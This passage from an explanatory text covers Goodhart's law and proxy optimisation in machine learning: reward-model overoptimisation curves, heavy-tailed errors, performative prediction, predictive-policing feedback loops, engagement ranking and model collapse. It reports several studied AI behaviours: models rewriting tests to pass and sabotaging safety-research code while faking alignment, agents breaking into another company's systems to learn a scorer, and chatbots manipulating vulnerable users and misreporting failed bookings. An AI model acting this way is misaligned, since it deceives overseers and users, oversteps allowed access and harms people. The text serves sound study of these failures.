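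Looking inside a network could in principle reveal a wrong rule before anyone has thought of a test that would expose it, but it can also mislead, as the CoinRun agent shows. The agent had two parts trained together, one that chose the moves and one that estimated how many points each situation was worth. Langosco and colleagues found that the estimates were highest next to the wall at the end of the level and hardly changed if a coin was visible. The estimates alone would suggest that the agent was heading for the wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent carried on through it to the right in all 114 trials where it reached the wall. The estimates came from the agent's own network, but they did not describe the rule that governed its moves.

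Experiments that change a model's internal activity give stronger evidence than ones that only record it. If subtracting a direction from a language model's activity makes its misaligned answers rarer, the direction has some influence on them, but it may be one influence among several, and the finding may not hold in other models. Earlier work had reported that a sudden turn in the fine-tuned weights marked the moment when a model became misaligned. Rao and colleagues saw such a turn when they first made their model misaligned, but not when they realigned it and made it misaligned again. A monitor that relied on the turn would have missed the second misalignment.

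Researchers outside the companies often can't inspect a model's internals. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune GPT-4o but doesn't release its weights or intermediate copies, so Schreiber and Goldstein could not search for a safe stopping point as they had with the open models. They lowered the learning rate instead, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the task performance. They could establish this only by questioning the finished model and comparing its answers with those of a model trained on secure code.

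## Estimating what stronger optimisation does to the result

A proxy can track the goal well until somebody tries hard to raise the proxy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now usually state Goodhart's law more simply, as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

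A reviewer can test whether stronger optimisation still improves the results by increasing it in steps and asking experts to judge a sample at each step. If the experts' ratings level off or fall while the proxy score keeps rising, the extra optimisation is wasted or harmful.

### Picking the best of a thousand

Suppose a company chooses the supplier with the highest score, where each score equals the supplier's true value plus an error. The value and the error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (average 0, standard deviation 1). A spreadsheet can simulate this with one row per supplier. Two columns contain =NORM.S.INV(RAND()), one for the value and one for the error, and a third column adds them to get the score. The company picks the supplier in the row with the highest score.

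Averaged over many recalculations, the best of 10 rows has a score of about 2.2 and a true value of about 1.1. With 1,000 rows, the winner has a score of 4.6 and a true value of 2.3. Half of the winning score is error in both cases, because the errors vary as much as the values. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves that, for normal distributions, the real share of the score is the variance of the values divided by the sum of the variances of the values and errors. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2, a fifth of the winning score would be real.

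The longer search was still worthwhile because it doubled the winner's true value. But the score became a worse forecast, overstating that value by 1.1 with 10 rows and by 2.3 with 1,000. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. A company that knows the variances can correct its forecast by halving every score. The correction doesn't change which supplier wins unless some suppliers' scores are noisier than others.

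### Errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the gain can disappear if the errors have heavy tails. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. You can try this by replacing the error column with =T.INV(RAND(),3), which draws from Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. Most draws look ordinary, but about one in a thousand is above 10.

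| Rows | Score, normal errors | True value, normal errors | Score, heavy-tailed errors | True value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 6.6 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 14 | 0.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 140 | 0.03 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the winner's true value is already falling by the time the sheet has 100 rows. At a million rows, close to Excel's limit, the winner has an enormous score but is hardly better than a supplier picked at random.

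The distribution of errors determines how a high score is likely to arise. With normal errors, a score of 10 is about 70 billion times as likely to come from a value of 5 and an error of 5 as from a value of 0 and an error of 10. With the heavy-tailed errors, the value of 0 and error of 10 are about 20,000 times as likely as the even split, so a long search finds the supplier with the largest error.

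*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that which form applies depends on the tails of the error distribution. In the spreadsheet, the errors are independent of the values, so over-optimising can do no worse than picking a random row. The result can fall below that only if the largest errors fall on bad options.

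Stronger optimisation can also fail when the error has light tails. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which the true values are standard normal and the score is exact for every value below −1 or above 1. Between −1 and 1, the score has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every true value, but the very highest scores come almost entirely from the mediocre options in this middle range, so the expected true value of the winner falls back to zero.

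### Four kinds of failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure fails under optimisation. The first is regressional Goodhart, in which optimisation selects for errors in the measure, as it does in the spreadsheet. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a team that drafts basketball players on height alone. The tallest player is rarely the best, even though taller players tend to be better.

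In extremal failure, optimisation reaches cases unlike those in which the proxy matched the goal. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns from ordinary answers that longer is better, and still scores longer answers higher after the extra length has stopped helping. In causal failure, the proxy is correlated with the goal, but raising the proxy does not advance the goal. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies this to unit tests, the automatic checks that programmers write for their own code. Careful programmers tend to write both good code and many tests, but a language model can add tests that pass without improving the code.

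Adversarial failure requires an agent that manipulates the proxy for its own ends. That agent may be a person who adapts to a score, and Gao and colleagues expect that it could one day be the model being trained.

It can be hard to tell which of the four kinds a failure belongs to. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, treat the kinds as possible analogues for failures in language models, and want evidence of the mechanism before anyone assigns a failure to one of them. A chatbot's very long answers, for instance, could be an extremal failure or a causal one. To check, a reviewer could pad some answers of ordinary length without adding information, then ask experts to compare the versions. If the reward model scores the padded versions higher and the experts don't prefer them, length was not a cause of quality, and the developers need ratings in which length varies separately from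 content. If padding isn't the problem, they may only need more ratings of very long answers.

### Where the pressure comes from

A regression fitted once, like the packing line, applies little optimisation pressure, but an analyst can add more by hand, for example by trying 1,000 versions and keeping the one that does best on held-back data. If all the versions are equally good and sampling error gives their test results a standard deviation of one percentage point, the chosen version will look about 3.2 points better than it is. Testing it on a new sample is enough to reveal this overfitting, which Gao and colleagues count as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the result on a limited sample.

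With a small model, people can also keep some of their preferences out of the optimisation. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) considers models that first learn accurate probabilities, with preferences about mistakes applied afterwards. If missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule is to act whenever the probability is above 20%. When the preferences change, the threshold moves and the model stays the same. Gans shows that under certain conditions this works at least as well as building the preferences into the loss, although people who find thresholds hard to use may be better off with the preferences built in. Developers can't separate the two steps in this way when they train a language model on ratings, because the raters' preferences are what they optimise.

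The most direct source of optimisation pressure in language models is best-of-n sampling. The model writes n answers to a request, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This works like the supplier spreadsheet, with answers as the rows. Reinforcement learning goes further because each step starts from the model that the previous step changed. An agent can also apply pressure without changing its parameters, by repeatedly rewriting a program until the tests pass.

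Researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far training has moved a model. For each output of the trained model, they calculate how many times more likely it is under the trained model than under the starting one, then average the logarithms of these ratios. If the starting model puts a list in half its answers, and the trained model puts one in all of them but is otherwise the same, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

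### Gao's overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, studied how true quality changes with this distance. Having people rate enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons to serve as proxies, and optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies. This let them measure both the proxy score and the gold score at every stage.

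The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Two formulas fitted the gold score well, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and the starting model scores 0:

- Best-of-n sampling: d × (α − β × d)
- Reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

The coefficient α measures how quickly optimisation raises the gold score at first, and β measures how quickly the proxy's flaws reduce that gain. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at 1.25, when d = α/(2β) = 2.5. Reaching that peak takes about 1,400 answers per request, whereas six or seven answers already give a score of 0.8. With 60,000 answers, the score drops to 1.16. Under reinforcement learning, the score declines more gradually as d increases, but training can move a model much further from its starting point than sampling can.

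The researchers chose the formula for best-of-n sampling after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per request, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000. They warn that the reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

If independent, normally distributed errors were the only problem, the gold score would have kept rising, as the true value does in the spreadsheet. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute its fall mainly to extremal failure.

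The size of the reward model mattered a lot. With the trained model fixed at 1.2 billion parameters, larger reward models led to higher peaks and gentler declines, and the coefficients changed smoothly enough to predict from the reward model's size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but repeating the same comparisons four times did not.

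The size of the trained model made less difference. The 6-billion-parameter model started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. Both peaked at nearly the same distance, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold score. The comparison covers only two sizes, from a generation of models that is now very old.

The distance is also a limited measure of optimisation pressure. Reinforcement learning covered a much greater distance than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so knowing a safe distance for one method is little help in choosing one for the other.

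One of the paper's examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 answers to choose from, a small reward model picked "A sponge". With 100 it picked a tornado, and with 30,000 a pothole. The gold scorer gave the sponge, the correct answer, 0.48 and the tornado −0.34, but it gave the pothole 0.55. The gold scorer is itself a model of human ratings, so the curves measure one model's errors using another model's scores.

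### How far a set of ratings will stretch

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports similar curves for methods that train a language model on comparisons without building a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these results, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Overoptimisation still occurs without a separate reward model because the comparisons are themselves a proxy.

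Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of ratings data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold scorer with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models of up to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found which number of answers per request, up to 8,192, gave the highest gold score. That score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

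This growth is very slow, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the square root of the logarithm by only 1.4. The spreadsheet result grows in a similar way, because the best of n normal draws grows roughly as the square root of 2 log n. In the theory behind the formula, the gain depends on the smaller of the KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. On that theory, developers should let the divergence grow to about that logarithm and no further. The limit is about 12.6 if all 300,000 comparisons bear on a request, and about 8 if only 1% do.

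The evidence for the exact formula is weaker than the evidence for slow growth in general. With the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about as well. The experiments also used a model's preferences instead of people's and reweighted existing answers without training a new model, so the result still needs testing in real training.

Khalaf and colleagues proved that, for best-of-n sampling and some related methods, under standard assumptions, the true reward either moves in one direction as optimisation gets stronger or changes direction exactly once. A developer with a sample of trusted scores can therefore look for the turning point, which Khalaf and colleagues call the hacking threshold. The theorem allows the reward to rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, although they describe the rise and fall as inevitable. If the reward falls and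 then rises, a developer who stops at the first sign of decline will miss the later improvement.

### Small errors in a large world

A proxy that is right nearly everywhere can still lead to the worst possible result. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two trains approach a junction and an agent controls its two switches. The agent has learned how much people value each of the four outcomes.

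| Outcome | Value to people | Value the agent learned |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three of the four outcomes, but if it optimises fully, it will crash the trains. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no outcome perfect, being wrong about one outcome can always cause such a catastrophe, however many outcomes there are. Having several perfect outcomes makes the accuracy requirement less strict, because the agent would have to underrate all of them and also overrate a bad one.

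These theorems establish which errors are possible, but not how likely they are. If training left one random outcome at the junction with a random value between 0 and 1, the chance of a crash would be 1 in 40. But larger worlds leave more room for mistakes. Twenty switches have about a million settings. If the agent gave random values to 1% of them and no setting had a true value above 0.9, about 1,000 of the randomly valued settings would score above the highest true value. A complete search would choose one of those, and its true value would be that of a random setting.

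Cross and colleagues conclude that developers should both improve an agent's training and limit how hard it optimises. One proposal is the quantiliser, which picks at random from the top options, for example the top 10%. In the supplier spreadsheet with heavy-tailed errors, this gives an expected true value of about 0.92 with either 1,000 or a million rows, compared with 0.35 and 0.03 respectively for the top-scoring row. When the errors are well behaved, the quantiliser does worse than choosing the top-scoring row. With normal errors and 1,000 rows, it gets 1.2, compared with 2.3 for the top-scoring row.

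### Whether more capable models exploit proxies more

Some researchers expect reward hacking to grow with capability. In their 2026 survey of the subject, Wang and colleagues set out to explain why it "gets worse as models get smarter". Alexander Pan and colleagues reported in 2022 that in some simulated environments the true reward dropped suddenly as agents became more capable. A simple argument for expecting this growth is that a model can't exploit a loophole it can't find. For example, a weak coding model can't pass by rewriting the test program if it doesn't know how to edit the file.

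Other results go against the idea that more capable models exploit their objectives more. In Gao's experiments, the larger model exploited the reward model no more than the smaller one did. In the 2024 work on training without a reward model, models with less capacity relied more heavily on simple features such as length. Even the tiny bicycle-riding agent of the 1990s exploited its reward by riding in circles.

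The two sides' results conflict partly because they compared different things. Gao and colleagues kept the reward model and the kind of task fixed, and their models could only write answers. The sudden drops came from agents acting in an environment, where a more capable agent can find a completely new way to score. Ulurmak and Kurban cite reports of recent models that exploited the software running a test, but they warn that these cases come from particular tasks and don't show how often such exploits happen.

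So "always" is wrong, but the evidence does support repeating the check whenever a more capable model takes over a task, even if the scorer hasn't changed, because a smooth curve from the old model may not continue for the new one. Gao and colleagues similarly warned that their own formulas could break down once models could deliberately manipulate the scorer.

### From padded answers to rewritten tests

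Wang and colleagues sort reward hacking by what the model exploits. In the mildest kind, the model exaggerates surface features that raters like, such as length or an agreeable tone. In a second kind, it exploits what the scorer doesn't check. If a mathematics test is marked only on the final answer, a lucky guess with invented working gets the same mark as a valid proof. A model can also learn the biases of the program or person judging it, or interfere with the test itself, for instance by rewriting the checks its code has to pass.

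They explain all of this as the result of reducing many human aims to one score, optimising strongly for it, and having scorers and models adapt to each other during training. This hypothesis is plausible and useful for organising the examples, but it doesn't predict when a model will move from padding its answers to rewriting tests.

Learning to cheat on one task can change how a model behaves on others. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) reports an experiment in which researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to do things that nobody had rewarded, including sabotaging code for safety research and pretending to share its developers' aims. Ordinary safety training then improved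 its behaviour in conversations but did not fully remove the problem when it worked as an agent.

When Anthropic's researchers told the model during training that exploiting the tasks was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour did not appear. This resembles the control experiment in which users asked for insecure code. In both cases the model still learned the narrow behaviour, but the context affected whether it spread. The study shows that the effect can occur in realistic training, but not how common it is, because the researchers told the model how to cheat and chose tasks that allowed it.

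In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August that they seemed to have done so mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked.

### Limiting the damage

The simplest remedy is to stop early, at the point where the trusted score is highest. Trusted scores are usually expensive, however, and the right stopping point for one kind of request may be wrong for another. Stopping this way also means selecting the best-scoring of many saved versions of a model. If the trusted scores are noisy, that version will look better than it is, so developers need fresh ratings to find out how good it is.

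Developers also subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence from the starting model. In Gao's experiments, this had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. At any given KL divergence, the model trained with the penalty scored no higher than the one trained without it, although the researchers suspected that other training settings might change this result.

A penalty of this kind can fail completely if the scorer's errors have heavy tails. Suppose the starting model produces a meaningless text once in a million answers, and the reward model mistakenly gives it 10,000 points. A trained model that produces the text once in a thousand answers raises its average score by about 10, even though the other 999 answers are no better than before. The KL divergence from the starting model is only 0.006, compared with 1.4 for choosing the best of 10 answers, so the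 penalty is tiny.

Kwa and colleagues checked whether real reward models make errors like this. They scored tens of thousands of texts with two open reward models and found mostly light tails. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. Giving the best one as the answer 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of 13, which is a very small gain for that much divergence. The search covered a tiny part of all possible texts, and the two models are small by current standards. The result also doesn't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues saw, because light-tailed, independent errors should not have produced it. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on quality, with the most overrated answers also tending to be bad.

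Developers can prevent extreme scores by capping the reward. Researchers who train agents on Atari games often limit each change in the score to between −1 and 1. But some goals themselves have heavy tails, and a trading agent with capped rewards would treat a ruinous loss the same as any smaller loss that reaches the cap.

Better scorers help with every method of optimisation. A larger reward model or more comparisons raise the peak, though the gains from extra data shrink quickly. Developers can also collect new ratings of the changed model's answers during training. If the coefficients in Gao's formula stay the same between rounds, covering a distance d in k rounds rather than one adds β × d × log k to the final gold score. Four rounds would add about 1.4 × β × d. Collecting new ratings reduces the extremal part of the problem, but the ordinary selection of errors remains. Wang and colleagues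 add that models and scorers trained together may end up with the same blind spots.

New ratings can't correct mistakes that the raters keep making. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people rated a robot hand's attempts to grasp a ball, and the hand learned to look as if it was grasping the ball. A reward model that predicted those ratings perfectly would have given it the top score.

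## Following how people and data respond to the model

Once people act on a model's output, the model influences the data its developers will use to test and retrain it. A high credit-risk score can lead to a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. A crime forecast determines where the police look for crime. Before trusting data collected after a model's launch, a reviewer should write down who acts on the output, what they do differently because of it, and how that changes the records.

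### When a forecast changes the outcome

Predictions that influence what they predict are called performative. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the term into machine learning. Suppose a bookshop forecasts each novel's weekly sales and gives more table space to novels with higher forecasts. One novel sells an average of 10 copies a week plus half the latest forecast. The first forecast is 0, so the novel sells 10 copies. The shop refits its model and forecasts 10, and the extra space raises sales to 15. The next forecasts are 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and they approach 20 because a forecast of 20 produces sales of 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20.

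| Extra sales per extra copy forecast | First four refitted forecasts | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | They approach 20 |
| 1 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | They rise by 10 every time |
| 1.5 | 10, 25, 47.5, 81.25 | They rise faster and faster |

If the response is one for one or stronger, the forecasts never settle (until the shop runs out of customers).

People can also respond in the opposite direction. Suppose drivers avoid a road when an app forecasts a delay, so the actual delay is 10 minutes minus 1.5 times the forecast, but never below zero. The app forecasts 0 minutes, then 10, then 0 again, and is wrong every day, although a forecast of 4 minutes would be right.

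Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated refitting settles on a single model if ε < γ/β. ε measures how far the data move when the model's parameters change by one unit, β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or data change, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. The condition ensures that the data respond weakly enough, given the shape of the loss, for each refit to bring the model closer to a fixed point. For squared errors, as in the bookshop, β and γ are both 2, so the condition requires the data to move by less than one unit for each unit change in the parameters. Refitting can sometimes settle even when the condition fails, but the paper gives examples in which it never settles.

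The theorem doesn't cover most neural networks, because their loss isn't convex in their weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore restates the problem in terms of a network's predictions, which are what people respond to.

Using older data can help too. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining settles in a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest. If the traffic app forecasts the average of all the delays so far, its forecasts after the initial 0 are 10, 5, 4.2 and 4.1, approaching the correct 4. Averaging wouldn't help the bookshop with a response of 1.5, whose forecasts would still rise without limit.

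### A stable prediction can be a bad one

A model is performatively stable if refitting it to the data it produces gives the same model. The bookshop's forecast of 20 is stable and accurate, but half of those sales come from the shop's decision to give the novel table space. A manager who took 20 as a measure of the novel's appeal would therefore overestimate it.

A stable model may not even have the lowest loss. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same numbers can describe loans. Suppose a lender has two equal-sized groups of borrowers. Without the lender's scores, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second would default. Each percentage point by which a published score exceeds 50% raises the actual default rate by 0.2 points, and each point below 50% lowers it by the same amount.

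| Model | Score for first group | Actual defaults in first group | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.2344 |
| Lowest loss | 66.7% | 63.3% | 0.2333 |

The second group's figures follow the same pattern in the opposite direction. The model with the lowest loss exaggerates the difference between the groups, which pushes their default rates further apart and makes the outcomes slightly easier to predict. A lender that minimised this loss would improve its predictions by causing more defaults in the first group.

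The stable and lowest-loss models are close together if the response is weak. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which refitting settles on the model with the highest loss. This happens when the strength of the response is between half the limit γ/β and the full limit, so it can happen even when the convergence condition is met. Stability also doesn't guarantee fairness. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes a version of refitting that adds protection for underrepresented groups.

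### How recorded crime follows patrols

Police databases contain the crimes that police find or hear about. An area with more patrols will therefore have more recorded crime, even if its residents commit no more crimes than anyone else.

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared drug crime in the Oakland police records with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. In 2010, two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many recorded drug arrests as the rest of the city, although estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly. They then gave the police records to an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police forces. For 2011, the algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

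Poor data alone could produce this much. To study the feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to its data each day. The gap between its forecasts for targeted and untargeted areas kept growing. The Markup (2021) points out that the study didn't use actual PredPol predictions. The survey estimates also assume that people commit drug crimes where they live, as Lum acknowledges in HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*.

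*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the growth with an urn that contains red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Every day, someone draws a ball, sends the only patrol to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, that person adds another ball of the same colour.

If crime is equally common in both areas, the share of red balls settles at a random value, and the starting mix alone determines how likely each value is. An urn that starts with 60 red and 40 black balls will usually end up between 50% and 70% red, so patrols never reveal that the areas have the same crime rate.

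If patrols are allocated according to recorded crime, and they find crime on 10% of visits to area A and 11% of visits to area B, B eventually gets all the patrols. When the patrols are evenly divided, 52.4% of new crime records come from B. When B gets 80% of the patrols, 81.5% do. B's share of new records is always a little larger than its current share of patrols, so its share of patrols keeps growing.

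The researchers correct for this by discarding some of the crimes that patrols discover. If 90% of patrols go to an area, the police discard 90% of the crimes they find there. Suppose areas A and B both have a crime rate of 10%, and over 1,000 days A gets 900 visits and B gets 100. Officers find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. After discarding 90% of the first and 10% of the second, they have 9 from each area, which correctly shows that the rates are equal.

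Ensign and colleagues tested this in simulations of the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents. Based on estimated drug use, the first area should have received 56.7% of patrols. It received 100% with the uncorrected urn, while its share approached 56.7% with the corrected urn. Giving equal weight to crimes that residents report reduces the error but doesn't remove it, and the paper's formula then gives the first area about 60% of patrols. The correction also worked for PredPol's algorithm without changes to its code, although the forecasts remained noisy.

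The correction assumes that officers on patrol find crime in proportion to its true rate. If they stop and search more people in one area than in another, the corrected records will still contain that bias.

CNAF, the French benefits agency, avoids much of this problem by fitting its score to files it chose at random. Amsterdam trained Smart Check on past investigations, so the city would have risked a similar loop if it had kept the model and retrained it on the cases the model flagged.

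### People who change their answers to pass

People may also deliberately change the information they give a model, which can produce the adversarial kind of Goodhart failure. Research on strategic classification studies this behaviour.

Suppose a bank accepts applicants with at most three credit cards. In the past, 5% of people with three cards defaulted, compared with 15% of people with four, and the two groups were the same size. If everyone with four cards cancels one before applying, 10% of applicants with three cards will default, because cancelling a card helps people meet the rule without making them more likely to repay.

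Perdomo and colleagues treat this as a special case of performative prediction. In their simulation, a lender uses logistic regression to predict defaults, and applicants can change some inputs, such as their number of open credit lines, but not others, such as age. Applicants change each input in proportion to its weight, and by more if it is easy to change. Repeated refitting settles under the same condition as before, but it only gets close to the lender's ideal rule, which is the one that works best after people have responded to it.

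Some changes are worth encouraging, such as paying off a debt, which may both raise an applicant's score and make them more likely to repay. If the bank dropped every input that people can change, it could no longer reward such improvements. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) surveys work on distinguishing improvement from gaming. Most of that work specifies what applicants want, whereas performative prediction only assumes a limit on how sharply the data can respond to the model.

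### What people engage with and what they want

Recommender systems learn from clicks, replies and viewing time, but people may not want more of everything they react to. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user, plus the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants rated the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from, and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

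In Milli and colleagues' 2023 preprint, the differences between the two feeds are in standard deviations (SD):

| Outcome | Twitter's ranking compared with the latest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger in the tweet | +0.47 SD |
| Anger in political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, overall | +0.06 SD |
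| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 SD |

Twitter's own experiments found that its ranking made people spend more time on the platform. But users said they liked the posts it chose only slightly more overall, and liked the political ones less.

The researchers then reordered each person's roughly 20 tweets by what that person had said they wanted. The new top ten were less angry, partisan and hostile than the ten Twitter had chosen. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The new top ten also included fewer tweets from political opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell without reducing the number of tweets from opponents. The reordering was exploratory and used a tiny pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter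 had picked for engagement, so the results might differ for a full feed.

A newer study suggests how the gap could reinforce itself. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. The values users said they held had a correlation of 0.30, on average, with the values expressed by the accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that the ranking amplified. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and a replication found a slight positive correlation for Republicans.

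Replies are one possible reason. People often reply to posts they disagree with, and X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. An angry reply could therefore lead X to show the user more posts that anger them. Epstein and colleagues note that they haven't tested this causal explanation.

### Chatbots that learn which users to exploit

A chatbot trained on users' ratings can learn what each kind of user will reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model talked to the users, and the researchers then trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

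In one setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about things like violence or drug use. When all the users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to give it. The researchers then had only 2% of users reward encouragement, and gave those users descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or overdependent on the therapist. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and still gave the others appropriate advice.

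In another setting, the chatbot's words changed what users did before they rated it. Users unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking, gave better ratings if they had gone ahead and enjoyed it, so the model learned to leave out the risks. The researchers admit this setting is unrealistic.

Standard tests mostly missed these changes. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model's scores for sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training. Adding ordinary safety data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but in a travel-booking task the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and started talking users out of booking instead.

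No real people took part, so the experiments don't measure how many users would reward such behaviour. The danger isn't purely hypothetical, since OpenAI had included user ratings in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025. Ratings from paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer.

### Training on model-written text

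A language model's output can also end up in the training data of later models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained on earlier models' output lost the rarer parts of the original data, an effect it called "model collapse".

Even a normal distribution can collapse when it is repeatedly refitted to its own samples. Suppose an analyst draws ten numbers from a normal distribution, fits a new normal distribution to them, draws ten more from that, and repeats. With the usual maximum-likelihood fit, each round reduces the variance by a tenth on average. After 50 rounds, the expected variance is 0.5% of the original, and nearly all the draws are almost identical.

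If the analyst keeps the original ten numbers and adds each new batch to them, the expected variance never falls below 84% of the original. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) describes the same contrast in the error of an estimate. With large samples, fitting only the newest data adds as much error variance each round as the first fit had. If the analyst keeps everything, the additions shrink to 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on of that amount, and the total never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first fit's error variance.

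*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that accumulating real and model-written data prevents collapse rather than only delaying it. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), however, finds that a fixed share of synthetic data does lasting damage, and that the damage is generally greater in larger models if the synthetic data differ enough from the real data.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. *Strong Model Collapse* compares a mixture of real and synthetic data with the same amount of purely real data, and a mixture can do worse in that comparison without getting worse every generation. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) adds that the share of real data can fall towards zero without causing collapse, as long as the real data stay in the training set. But *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that some models collapse even then. Developers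 should still keep their original data, because otherwise they can't measure what a later model has lost.

The loop would be stronger if language models also chose which texts to keep or recommend. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked models and people to choose between two items, one described by a person and the other by GPT-4.

| Items | Models choosing GPT-4's version | People choosing GPT-4's version |
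|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

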